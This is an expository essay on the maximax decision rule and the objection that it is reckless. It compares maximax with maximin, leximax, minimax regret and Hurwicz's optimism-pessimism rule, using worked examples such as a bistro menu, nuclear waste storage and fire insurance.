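# The recklessness objection to the maximax rule

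## Choosing without probabilities, and what maximax says

Maximax is a rule for making decisions when the agent knows what might happen but not how likely any of it is. The agent finds the best possible outcome of each available act and chooses the act whose best outcome ranks highest. Critics call the rule reckless because an act's other outcomes, however bad, have no effect on the choice.

Maximax belongs to normative decision theory, which concerns how a rational agent ought to choose rather than how people in fact choose. The philosopher Martin Peterson, in his textbook *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009), distinguishes rational decisions from right ones. A decision is right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome. It is rational if the agent does what she has most reason to do, given the information she has at the time. At Narva in 1700, King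 Carl of Sweden sent 8,000 troops against a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. Peterson counts the attack as right but irrational. Maximax is a proposal about rationality in this sense, so whether a gamble happens to succeed does not show whether the rule is correct.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might turn out that matters to the choice and is outside the agent's control. An outcome is what results from a given act in a given state. The acts and states must be defined so that the agent performs exactly one act and exactly one state obtains.

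A decision matrix sets these out in a table, with a row for each act and a column for each state. Peterson's first example is Columbus in the Canary Islands in September 1492, deciding whether to sail west in search of a route to the Far East:

| | His geography is correct | There is other land to the west | There is no land to the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail west | Rich and famous | Famous but not rich | Dead |
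| Do not sail | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |

The state in the middle column turned out to be the true one, but Columbus could not know that when he chose, and the matrix represents the problem as he faced it. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma gives the general form, in which *n* acts and *m* states yield *n* × *m* outcomes, one for each cell.

A matrix does not settle a choice unless the agent also has some valuation of the outcomes and, for many rules, some information about the states. The valuation usually takes the form of utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The last part of this section returns to how much those numbers mean.

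### Ignorance and risk

Maximax is a rule for decisions under ignorance, in which the agent knows which acts are open to her and which outcomes they may have, but cannot assign probabilities to the states. In a decision under risk, she has those probabilities.

Heart transplants have involved both kinds of decision. In 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard offered the first human-to-human heart transplant to Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart disease. Barnard knew that his method worked fairly well on animals, but nobody had any basis for estimating its chances in a person. Peterson describes this as a decision under ignorance. Surgeons have since performed thousands of transplants and tracked the results, so the same choice is now a decision under risk. In Peterson's simplified figures, 71.2% of patients live on average another 14.8 years, 13.9% live 3.9 years, 7.8% live 2.1 years, and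 7.1% die within weeks, while a patient who declines can expect about 1.5 years. The usual rule for decisions under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. For the operation the sum is about 11 years, so a patient who cares only about expected years of life should accept. Washkansky could not make this calculation because he did not have the probabilities.

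Decision theorists use the word "uncertainty" inconsistently. Luce and Raiffa, in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter of their 1957 textbook, use it for choices without probabilities. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, reserves it for partial knowledge of the probabilities, as on a morning when he left his umbrella at home knowing only that the probability of rain was above 5 per cent and below 99. He uses "ignorance" for having no knowledge of the probabilities. Thoma mentions a scheme in which "uncertainty" covers cases where the agent can make subjective judgements of probability, which is nearly the reverse of Luce and Raiffa's usage. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls "decisions under uncertainty" an unfortunate name for decisions under ignorance, because it suggests any decision in which the agent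 is not certain of the result, which would include decisions under risk. "Ignorance" is the clearer word, even though some theorists doubt that an agent ever lacks probabilities.

### Monkfish or hamburger

Peterson, in *Decisions under ignorance*, the chapter of his textbook on such choices, opens with a dinner. Jane is eating at a newly opened French bistro in Santa Barbara, and there are two main courses on the menu, monkfish and hamburger. Monkfish is excellent when a first-class chef cooks it, but it is difficult to cook, and the starter was rather poor. Almost any restaurant can produce an edible hamburger. Jane knows too little about the place to put any probability on getting good monkfish. The matrix below includes the option of skipping the main course, as in *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online primer of 2013 by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author:

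| | Good chef | Bad chef |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburger | Edible hamburger | Edible hamburger |
| Monkfish | Good monkfish | Terrible monkfish |
| No main course | Hungry | Hungry |

Jane likes good monkfish best. She prefers an edible hamburger both to terrible monkfish and to going hungry.

Hardly anyone disputes that an act should be rejected if another weakly dominates it, which means that the other act is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The hamburger is better than no main course whether the chef is good or bad, so it dominates going hungry, and Jane can cross out the bottom row. Washkansky could use the same principle to decide without probabilities. If the operation failed he would die, as he would without it, and if it worked he would live on for some time.

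The principle applies only if the agent's act does not influence which state obtains. crazy88 and the co-author give the example of a person deciding whether to steal a coat, where the states are being charged with theft and not being charged. In either state the person is better off having stolen the coat, so stealing dominates. But stealing also makes the charge more likely, and the matrix leaves that out. Jane's case meets the condition because her order has no effect on the chef's abilities.

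Neither of the two dishes dominates the other, however, because monkfish is better if the chef is good and the hamburger is better if the chef is bad. To choose between them, Jane needs a rule that trades one column off against the other, and the rules for decisions under ignorance differ on how to do this.

Under maximin, she compares the worst outcome of each order. These are terrible monkfish and an edible hamburger, so she orders the hamburger. Under maximax, she compares the best outcome of each order. These are good monkfish and, again, an edible hamburger, so she orders the monkfish.

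Stated formally, let u(a, s) be the utility of the outcome of act *a* in state *s*, and let max u(a) be the largest of these values as *s* ranges over all the states. Then maximax is the rule:

prefer *a* to *b* if and only if max u(a) > max u(b).

If the two maxima are equal, the agent is indifferent between the acts. Maximin is defined the same way, with "min" in place of "max", where min u(a) is the smallest value in the act's row. Gray's course slides, *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, classify maximin under "security rules" and maximax under "optimism". Hansson calls the worst possible outcome of an act its security level and the best possible outcome its hope level.

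### The neighbouring rules

Maximin is older and better known than maximax. According to Hansson, John von Neumann first proposed it as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and Abraham Wald extended it to "games against nature", in which the agent faces only an unknown state of the world.

Both rules can end in ties, and each has a version that breaks them. Under leximin, if two acts tie on their worst outcomes, the agent compares their second-worst outcomes, then their third-worst, and so on until she finds a difference. Under leximax, she starts with the best outcomes and works down in the same way. Suppose the bistro also sold a chef's menu, which would get Jane the same good monkfish if the chef is good and a passable omelette if the chef is bad. Under maximax, she would be indifferent between this menu and the plain monkfish, because their best outcomes are identical. Under leximax,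 she would go on to compare the second-best outcomes and choose the chef's menu, because she prefers a passable omelette to terrible monkfish.

Minimax regret requires a little arithmetic. The regret of an act in a state is the amount by which it falls short of the best act in that state, and the agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. Hansson illustrates it with three methods of storing nuclear waste, whose utilities reflect how much radiation people would eventually receive:

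| Method | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 |
| 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 |

The best figures in the three columns are 0, −50 and −100. Subtracting each entry from the best figure in its column gives regrets of 1, 50 and 0 for method 1, of 0, 650 and 800 for method 2, and of 20, 0 and 10 for method 3. The largest regrets are 50, 800 and 20, so an agent who minimises the largest regret chooses method 3. Maximin leads to method 1, because its worst outcome, −100, is better than the worst outcome of either other method. Maximax leads to method 2, whose best outcome, 0, is the highest figure in the table.

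Another approach uses the principle of insufficient reason to turn a choice under ignorance into a choice under risk. If the agent has no reason to think one state likelier than another, she gives them all the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson calls the whole procedure the Laplace rule. In the waste example, each state gets a probability of one third, so methods 1, 2 and 3 have expected utilities of −67, about −533 and −60. The agent therefore chooses method 3 again, though by a narrow margin over method 1.

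The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951, which scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Maximax and maximin are the two extreme cases of this rule.

### What the utilities have to mean

These rules differ in how much information they need from the numbers in the matrix. On an ordinal scale, the numbers only rank the outcomes. If 4 stands for good monkfish and 3 for an edible hamburger, Jane prefers the fish, but the gap of 1 has no meaning, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so we can say that the gap between one outcome and a second is twice the gap between the second and a third.

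Renumbering Jane's outcomes shows which kind of scale each rule needs. Suppose she ranks good monkfish highest (4), followed by an edible hamburger (3), going hungry (2) and terrible monkfish (1). Replacing the 4 with 100 keeps the same order, so on an ordinal scale nothing has changed.

| | Using 4, 3, 2, 1 | Using 100, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Monkfish | Monkfish |
| Maximin | Hamburger | Hamburger |
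| Minimax regret | Hamburger | Monkfish |
| Insufficient reason | Hamburger | Monkfish |

Maximax and maximin select the same dishes as before, because finding the highest or lowest item on a list requires only a ranking. The same is true of leximax, leximin and dominance. The other two rules reverse their choices. The monkfish's average rises from 2.5 to 50.5, compared with 3 for the hamburger. The largest regret from ordering the hamburger rises from 1 to 97, while the largest from ordering the monkfish stays at 2. Rules that average or subtract give stable answers only if the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, so they need an interval scale, as does Hurwicz's rule.

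The standard way to obtain such a scale uses gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strongly, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chances until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are conventional, as they are for temperature, but once the agent has fixed them, every other number follows.

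The usual construction of interval utilities relies on probabilities, even if they are only the stated chances of an imaginary lottery. The economist Eric Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thought it "perhaps a bit odd" to build a theory that rejects probabilities on preferences that must obey probabilistic axioms, so he worked out what remains when the agent can only rank outcomes. The theorems that single out Hurwicz's rule and the principle of insufficient reason no longer hold. Maskin proved instead that, if the ranking has enough distinct levels, any rule that meets a short list of conditions must be either leximin or leximax. The conditions include respecting weak dominance, ignoring how the states are labelled, and using only the order of the outcomes. To get leximin alone, he added a condition called weak pessimism, under which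 the agent does not always choose as if the best possible outcome will occur.

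## The charge of recklessness and the replies to it

A homeowner can insure a $100,000 house against fire for $100. This example, which crazy88 and a co-author use to show how to draw up a decision matrix, also shows why maximax worries people. The best outcome without insurance is an intact house and no premium to pay, which is $100 better than the best outcome with insurance. An owner who follows maximax therefore goes without insurance, and would do so even if the premium were one cent.

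The objection generalises from cases like this:

1. A rational rule must let a possible catastrophe count against an act when another act avoids it at small cost.
2. Maximax ranks acts by their best outcomes alone, so a possible catastrophe never counts against an act.
3. Therefore maximax is not a rational rule.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 nearly restates the rule. Its only exception is an act whose best possible outcome is a catastrophe. Even if the owner gives the loss of the house a utility of minus a billion, maximax leads to the same choice, because that number is never the largest in its row. A danger can affect the choice only by making the best outcome worse. For example, if an uninsured owner would lie awake worrying even in a year without a fire, maximax counts the worry but still ignores the fire.

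That leaves premise 1, which is weaker than it may look. It does not require people to avoid catastrophe no matter what they give up, so those who think maximin far too timid can accept it. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, describes a very similar principle. He calls an act "quasi-dominant" if it is roughly as good as its rivals or better in every state, and vastly better in at least one. Insurance qualifies because it costs $100 if there is no fire and saves almost $100,000 if there is. Hubin thinks we all accept that one should choose a quasi-dominant act if it is reasonable to believe that the states in which it does better have a non-negligible probability.

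A defender of maximax can object to that condition, because an agent who has no probabilities cannot say that the chance of a fire is non-negligible. The objection is fair, and it shows that premise 1 assumes slightly more than ordinary dominance, which needs no assumption about probabilities. But the agent has no better grounds for calling the chance negligible, and a maximaxer chooses exactly as she would if the chance were negligible.

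Hansson distinguishes two ways in which a theory of rational choice can fail. It fails weakly if there is some problem in which a person can depart from it without being irrational, and strictly if there is some problem in which a person who follows it cannot be rational. It is easy to argue that maximax fails weakly, because hardly anyone would call a homeowner irrational for buying insurance. The recklessness objection is that maximax fails strictly. Showing this requires a case in which following maximax is irrational, with higher stakes than those of a homeowner who goes without insurance.

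### The nuclear waste table

Hansson's three methods of storing nuclear waste supply one. Under maximax the planner chooses method 2, and setting it beside method 1, the choice under maximin, shows what she is trading:

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 |
| Gain or loss from choosing method 2 | +1 | −600 | −800 |

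She gains 1 if the rock is stable and loses 600 or 800 if it is not. Maximax would still lead to method 2 if the −900 were −9,000 or −9 million.

The trade is odd, because a planner who had probabilities and maximised expected utility would prefer method 2 to method 1 only if she thought stable rock at least 99.8 per cent likely. She would need to be surer still if human intrusion were the main threat. A geologist might be that confident about a particular site, but the planner, by hypothesis, is not.

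A maximaxer could answer that "small cost" makes sense only on an interval scale. If the figures merely rank the outcomes, the step from −1 to 0 is neither small nor large, and premise 1 does not apply. This is correct about scales, and it explains why the objection is weaker when the agent can only rank the outcomes. But people choosing a waste store also know that slightly more radiation from an intact store matters little compared with what would escape from a ruptured one.

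The two examples also differ in who bears the loss. The homeowner risks her own house, while the planner risks the health of people who may never have heard of her and who stand to gain one unit if things go well. Calling both reckless conflates the charge of imprudence with that of wronging other people, and one can accept either charge without the other. Someone who thinks adults may risk their own fortunes as they please can allow the homeowner to follow maximax and still forbid the planner to do so.

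Hansson reports the usual view that decision theory applies only after ethical and political norms are settled. On that view, when we assess maximax as a rule of rationality, the utilities must include the wrong done to the neighbours. The utilities in the waste table already include it, since they reflect how much radiation people would receive. A planner who cares about those people as much as about herself faces the same numbers, and maximax still leads her to choose method 2, so better motives would not make the rule safe.

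In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas use "recklessness" for a different view. On that view, however good a sure payoff is and however tiny a known probability is, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better. Someone who follows maximax has no probabilities to work with, and is called reckless for disregarding the bad outcomes.

### Ties and leximax

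Maximax has a further defect, which does not depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a small cost. Suppose one act yields 10 in the first state and 5 in the second, and another yields 10 in the first state and −1,000 in the second. Maximax ranks them equally because their best outcomes are equal. Unlike the homeowner, who stood to save $100, an agent who chooses the second act over the first gains nothing in any state.

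The first act weakly dominates the second, so a rule that ranks them equally violates a condition that Schwarz calls strong statewise dominance in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. Schwarz points out that maximin violates the same condition. It does so when two acts have the same worst outcome and one is otherwise better.

Leximax breaks the tie by comparing the second-best outcomes, 5 and −1,000, so the agent takes the safe act. It does not change the choice in the waste table, where the best outcomes differ and the comparison stops at the first step. If method 2 scored −1 in stable rock instead of 0, the two methods would tie on their best outcomes. The planner would then compare −100 with −700 and choose method 1, so whether losses of several hundred affect the choice depends on a one-unit difference in the best case.

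The leximax repair also has a drawback, because the agent's choice can change when one state is split into two. Suppose act A yields 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, while act B yields 3 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The best outcomes tie at 10, so under leximax the agent compares the second-best, 0 and 3, and chooses B. Now let her list light rain and heavy rain as separate states, with the same outcomes in both. Act A yields 10, 10 and 0, and act B yields 3, 3 and 10. The second-best outcomes are now 10 and 3, so she switches to A, although nothing about the weather or the payoffs has changed.

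Gustafsson proved that some such trouble is unavoidable. As Schwarz presents the result, no rule can satisfy strong statewise dominance, give the same ranking when the agent splits a state in two, and also meet three other conditions. The rule must rank options transitively, rank any two options the same way whether or not a third is available, and rank two options equally if they differ only in which of two states brings which outcome. Maximax gives the same ranking when a state is split but violates dominance, while leximax satisfies dominance but can change its ranking when a state is split.

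### What the textbooks say

Textbooks criticize maximax more mildly than its reputation suggests. Hansson quotes Anatol Rapoport, who in 1989 found the rule difficult to justify as a rational principle, "reflecting, as it does, wishful thinking". That charge differs from recklessness, because wishful thinking is a fault in what someone believes, and a reckless person may have accurate beliefs but weigh them badly. The uninsured homeowner, for example, may know that houses burn down. Hubin says more carefully that maximax selects the acts an agent would choose if she assumed that the state of nature will be the best one possible given her choice. Someone can follow the rule without making that assumption.

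Hansson then offers a small defence of maximaxers, writing that life would probably be duller if nobody were ever one. In his example, a woman who has won a holiday at a secret destination leaves her umbrella at home. The worst she can suffer is soaked clothes, which are not a catastrophe, so premise 1 does not rule out her choice. One can enjoy the company of such people, and even be one on holiday, without thinking that a rational agent should choose this way in general.

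crazy88 and the co-author do not call maximax reckless at all. They state the rule as the natural counterpart of maximin, remark that the optimism-pessimism rule is more popular among decision theorists, and move on to that. Peterson likewise gives maximax no section of its own in the second edition of the textbook, where it shares one with the optimism-pessimism rule. The criticism that crazy88 and the co-author do make covers the rules for ignorance as a group: an agent who uses them wilfully disregards relevant information. They grant that this could be sensible for an agent with little computing power, but see no reason for an ideal agent to do it. The complaint fits maximax very well. It fits maximin just as well, and that is where most replies to the recklessness charge begin.

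### Is maximin any better?

Maximin has its own embarrassing cases. crazy88 and the co-author offer this one:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $1 | $10,001.01 |
| Sure thing | $1.01 | $1.01 |

An agent who follows maximin or leximin takes the sure thing, even though most people would think it rational to risk a cent for the chance of an extra $10,000.

In Schwarz's more colourful version, two people walking in a park find a discarded plastic bag that seems to have something in it. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green, in which case the other owes a penny. Under maximin, the other person must refuse the offer.

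The economist John Harsanyi made the same complaint in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight to get there. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the job at home because the plane might crash. This case is weaker evidence than the other two because Harsanyi stipulates that the probability of a crash is very small. A defender of maximin can reply that the rule was meant only for agents who do not know the probabilities.

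Hubin turns the point into a demand. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles of justice, without knowing what place they would have in society, should follow maximin. One of Rawls's reasons was that they could not work out probabilities. Hubin answers that this tells against maximising expected utility and does nothing to favour maximin over the alternatives. Maximin selects the same acts as an assumption that the world will be as bad as it can be, given one's choice, and maximax the same acts as the opposite assumption. Rawls therefore owes an argument that such extreme caution is more reasonable than "the daring maximax principle". (Rawls had other reasons, which turn on how much people would care about gains above a guaranteed minimum.)

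This is right as a criticism of maximin. Not knowing the probabilities is no more a reason to act as if the worst will happen than to act as if the best will. Saying that catastrophes matter more than windfalls doesn't defend maximin either, because a utility scale that measures the gaps between outcomes should already reflect how much each outcome matters.

This reply fails as a defence of maximax, and its own examples show why. In a reversed version of the deal in the park, the finder wins a penny if the bag holds the marked tetrahedron and owes a million pounds if it does not. Maximax requires the finder to accept, since a penny is better than nothing. This choice looks bad for the same reason as maximin's choice in the original deal, because in both the agent lets a trifle outweigh an enormous stake. Anyone who rejects maximin on that ground has accepted the consideration behind premise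 1. Maximax is also not the only alternative to maximin, since minimax regret and the principle of insufficient reason both lead to the gamble in the case with the extra $10,000.

Schwarz goes further, arguing that all rules for deciding without probabilities are "terrible" and that this helps to explain why a minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities. If that is correct, maximin and maximax are indeed symmetrical, but the symmetry does not help to defend either rule.

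### Sunstein's case for maximax

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, endorses maximax more directly than anyone else in recent writing on regulation, though only for some cases. Suppose a regulator must either ban a new technology or allow it. Compared with a ban, allowing it would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and no one can say how likely either is. Under maximin, the regulator would ban it. Sunstein thinks she might well prefer maximax here, because when two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, she should choose that one.

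The verdict is sensible, but other rules reach it too. The largest regret from a ban is $2 billion, and the largest from allowing the technology is $10 million, so minimax regret also leads to allowing it. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely gives the same answer, as does a weighted average of the best and worst cases, even if the best case gets a weight of only 1 per cent. Of the rules considered so far, only maximin and leximin lead to the ban.

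Sunstein's reasoning differs from maximax in requiring the downsides to be roughly equal. If the technology's worst case were a loss of $10 trillion a year, maximax would still lead to allowing it, but Sunstein's argument would no longer apply. To check that the downsides are roughly equal, a regulator has to judge how far apart the worst outcomes are, which takes more than a ranking. Sunstein acknowledges this and proposes a rough balancing of gains and losses that doesn't require probabilities. In Hubin's terms, allowing the technology is quasi-dominant in the original case. The example therefore supports giving the best case some weight, but not ignoring everything else. The principle that makes the example persuasive also rules out method 2.

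### Choices that repeat

In the examples so far, each agent chooses only once. Optimism looks better when the agent will face the same choice many times and can learn from the results. Suppose Jane moves to Santa Barbara and plans to eat at the bistro fifty times. Good monkfish is worth 10 to her, a hamburger 6 and terrible monkfish 0. If she always orders the hamburger, she gets 300. If she tries the monkfish once and then sticks with whichever dish is better, she gets 500 if the chef is good and 294 if the chef is bad. She risks losing 6 for a chance to gain 200. If she follows maximin at every dinner, she always orders the hamburger and never learns whether the chef is good.

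*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes a social form of the same problem. It presents a mathematical model of what the philosopher Morton calls "pessimism traps". People who expect to fail choose modest goals over ambitious ones, and their choices add to the discouraging evidence available to them and to others in a similar position. Yet Morton doesn't recommend simply becoming optimistic as the cure, and supports optimistic beliefs only in some situations, after critical thought.

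In any case, repetition is an awkward defence of maximax. Harvey Langholtz gives the standard advice that maximising expected value produces the highest long-run average over many repetitions, while maximax suits someone who wants a single chance at the top payoff whatever the risk. Jane's experiment is justified because she has so little to lose. If one bad monkfish could kill her, the experiment would be foolish, even though the best case would be unchanged.

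Researchers who design learning algorithms have run into this limit. In a common method, "optimism under uncertainty", a program favours options that might turn out well, so that it gathers evidence about them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) objects that the method assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, which is false when a mistake is irreparable, as it may be in surgery or autonomous driving. For such settings the paper instead recommends inaction over risky action when evidence is thin, and it models a learner that can abstain.

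*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment in which caution, too, led to worse results in some settings. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, without knowing at the start which is which. In risky worlds the better-paying lever is also a trap. The experiment compared ordinary Bayesian agents, which put a probability on the world's being risky, with a cautious agent that left this probability open. When the Bayesian agents began with a badly mistaken confidence that the world was safe, they kept pulling the trapped lever and suffered catastrophes at a high rate. In a relatively safe setting, the cautious agent did substantially worse than the Bayesian agents. None of these agents followed maximax, and the Bayesian ones failed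 because their probabilities were wrong. But a maximaxer would also have chosen the trapped lever for as long as its best payout looked higher, however likely the trap.

The reply from repetition is therefore a defense of optimism only when the agent has some assurance that she can survive a mistake and choose again. Jane has that assurance at the bistro, but the planner with the nuclear waste does not, because people may discover that method 2 was a mistake only after the radiation has reached them.

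## Hurwicz's compromise between the best and the worst case

Jane and Sunstein's regulator both had good reason to give the best case some weight, but not all of it. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that divides the weight in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago. The agent picks a number α between 0 and 1 as the weight on an act's best outcome and puts the rest on its worst:

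score of *a* = α × max u(a) + (1 − α) × min u(a).

She then chooses the act with the highest score. At α = 1 this is maximax, and at α = 0 it is maximin.

Hansson notes, following Isaac Levi, that the economist G. L. S. Shackle had already put forward Hurwicz's idea in 1949. According to Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, Shackle's 1949 book, *Expectation in Economics*, rejected the use of probabilities as decision weights. Hurwicz later developed the theory behind his rule with Kenneth Arrow, and their essay came out in 1972 in a volume honouring Shackle. In the 1977 printing of the essay, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz place their conclusions much closer to Shackle's than to those of Leonard Savage and the other founders of subjective probability.

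crazy88 and the co-author illustrate the rule with an example of Peterson's:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 55 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 36 | 100 |
| Act 2 | 50 | 87 | 55 | 90 | 75 | 70 |

Act 1's payoffs range from 10 to 100 and act 2's from 50 to 90. An agent with α = 0.85 scores act 1 at 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 10 = 86.5 and act 2 at 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84, so she chooses act 1. At α = 0.8 both acts score 82, and below that she chooses act 2.

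Some authors put the weight α on the worst outcome, so a high α means caution. Hansson does this in an example about a holidaymaker deciding whether to pack an umbrella. Taking the umbrella is worth 15 in any weather, and leaving it behind is worth 18 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. The holidaymaker packs the umbrella if α is above 1/6. If α were the weight on the best outcome instead, the holidaymaker would pack it if α were below 5/6.

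### How much a catastrophe counts

In the nuclear waste table, method 1 ranges from −100 to −1, method 2 from −900 to 0, and method 3 from −110 to −20. Their scores are −100 + 99α, −900 + 900α and −110 + 90α. Method 1 beats method 3 at every α, because both its best and its worst outcome are better. Method 2 beats method 1 only if α exceeds 800/801 (about 0.99875). Even a planner with α = 0.99, who is about as optimistic as anyone could reasonably be, chooses method 1, which scores −1.99 compared with −9 for method 2.

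The homeowner's case is similar. If dollars measure utility, the owner declines the $100 insurance policy only if α is above 0.999, and declines a one-cent policy only if α is above 0.9999999.

So for every α below 1, a possible catastrophe counts against an act, as the recklessness objection requires, and a worse catastrophe lowers the act's score further. But among an act's bad outcomes, only the worst affects its score. Method 2 also risks −700 in a geological catastrophe, and its score would be the same if that figure were −899 or −1.

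A more serious difficulty is that an agent with any fixed α above 0, however cautious, will risk any finite loss if the best case is good enough. Suppose a safe act is worth 0 and a gamble could lose 1,000,000. An agent with α = 0.01 is extremely cautious, yet she accepts the gamble once its best case exceeds 99,000,000, because 1 per cent of that equals 99 per cent of the loss. In general, an agent accepts a possible loss of L once the best case exceeds L × (1 − α)/α.

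Suppose the finder of the plastic bag in the park wins £100 million if it holds the marked tetrahedron and owes £1 million if it does not. If pounds measure utility, a finder with α = 0.01 takes the deal. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the tetrahedron 2 per cent likely would take it too, but she would need grounds for the 2 per cent. The finder's α is the same whatever the prize depends on, so anyone who wants her to accept a gamble need only describe a better best case. This resembles recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, with α in place of the tiny probability.

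### Ceilings, floors and partial evidence

Bounded utilities would stop the best case from growing without limit. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) follows Savage in assuming that utilities have an upper and a lower bound, but does so to test whether a decision rule would recommend itself. If no prize could be worth more than 50 million to the finder, the best case could add at most 500,000 to her score at α = 0.01. The possible loss subtracts 990,000, so she would refuse.

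An upper bound helps only if it is low enough compared with the losses at stake, and a lower bound makes it less effective. If nothing could be worse for the finder than −1,000,000, a best case above 99,000,000 would outweigh every possible catastrophe. The bounds also have to describe what the agent cares about, since setting them to get a desired verdict would amount to choosing the verdict.

Another repair is to add a floor, so that the agent first rejects every act whose worst outcome falls below some minimum, however good its best outcome, and then applies the rule to the rest. *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, by Schwarz, gives an example that shows why someone might want this. In one choice, a person prefers an option that pays $10,000 or $900,000 to one that loses $10,000 or pays $1 million, because she does not want to risk a loss. In another, she prefers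 $8,000 or $20,000 to $10,000 or $12,000, because she cannot lose money either way. Both preferences look reasonable, but if dollars measure utility, the first requires an α below 1/6 and the second an α above 1/5, so no single α allows both. A floor at zero rules out the option that could lose money, so she can use an α above 1/5 and keep both preferences.

The choice then depends on where the floor is set. In the waste table, a floor of −100 leaves only method 1, −1,000 leaves all three methods, and −50 leaves none, so the planner would need another rule to choose among unacceptable acts. A floor also treats an act just below it very differently from one just above. Letting α shrink gradually as the worst case gets worse would avoid this abrupt change. Hurwicz's broader theory allows weights that vary with the best and worst values, but the agent must then justify a whole schedule of weights.

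The most convincing repair is available only to an agent who has some evidence about probabilities. In the α-maxmin model, which economists use for such cases, she starts with the set of probability distributions she cannot rule out, works out an act's expected utility under each, and takes a weighted average of the highest and the lowest. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts the model for a central planner partly because it requires no probabilities over the distributions in the set. If the set contains every distribution, the model reduces to Hurwicz's rule, since one distribution makes the best outcome certain and another the worst. But if the finder can at least say that the chance of a marked tetrahedron is below one in a billion, even the highest expected value of the £100 million deal is close to −£1 million, and she refuses it whatever weight α she uses.

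### What could justify a particular α?

Hansson describes α as reflecting the agent's degree of optimism or pessimism, which could mean a belief or an attitude.

Hurwicz's α cannot be a belief about which state is likely. In Peterson's example, act 1 has its best outcome in state 6 and act 2 has its best outcome in state 4. An agent with α = 0.85 would have to think that state 6 is 85 per cent likely when considering act 1, and that state 4 is 85 per cent likely when considering act 2.

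The more promising view is that α expresses an attitude to risk. In *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), Pettigrew takes this view of the weights in a more general version of the rule. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) proves a result for the α-maxmin model that fits this view. If one person puts more weight on the worst case than another does, she will take a sure thing whenever the other would. Schwarz doubts the view, because a person who likes taking risks might still weight the worst case heavily if she believes she is unlucky in her gambles.

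If α is an attitude, a defender of maximax can say that α = 1 is one attitude among many. The critic can answer that it is the only value at which the worst case has no effect. But this answer rules out only α = 1, and an agent with α = 0.99999999 would still turn down the one-cent insurance policy. Anyone who thinks this agent is also reckless needs to set a limit on α somewhere below 1, and the recklessness objection doesn't determine exactly where.

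The mathematician John Milnor, who studied the rival criteria in *Games Against Nature* (1951), found a condition that fixes α at 0. As Maskin reports it, the condition requires that if two acts are both optimal, an even mixture of them is optimal too. Suppose there are three states, act A yields 1 only in the second, and act B yields 1 only in the third, with payoffs of 0 otherwise. Both acts score α. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her expected payoff is 0 in the first state and ½ in each of the others, so the mixture scores α/2. For any α above 0, she would therefore rather take either act than toss the coin, even though she is indifferent between the two acts.

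This preference looks strange, and someone who wants to hedge will find Milnor's condition natural. But an optimist can reply that the coin toss replaces a possible 1 with a possible ½, and that we should expect a person who gives weight to the best case to mind this.

Milnor's work also gives a way to measure α. An agent's α equals the sure payoff that she values as much as an act that pays 1 in some states and 0 in others. If that payoff is 0.3, her α is 0.3. This method measures the α she has been using, but doesn't show whether she should keep it.

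### Why only the extremes matter

Hurwicz did have an argument for ignoring everything between the best and the worst case. Pettigrew gives a simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, with four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- They form an ordering, so that if she likes *a* at least as much as *b*, and *b* at least as much as *c*, she likes *a* at least as much as *c*.
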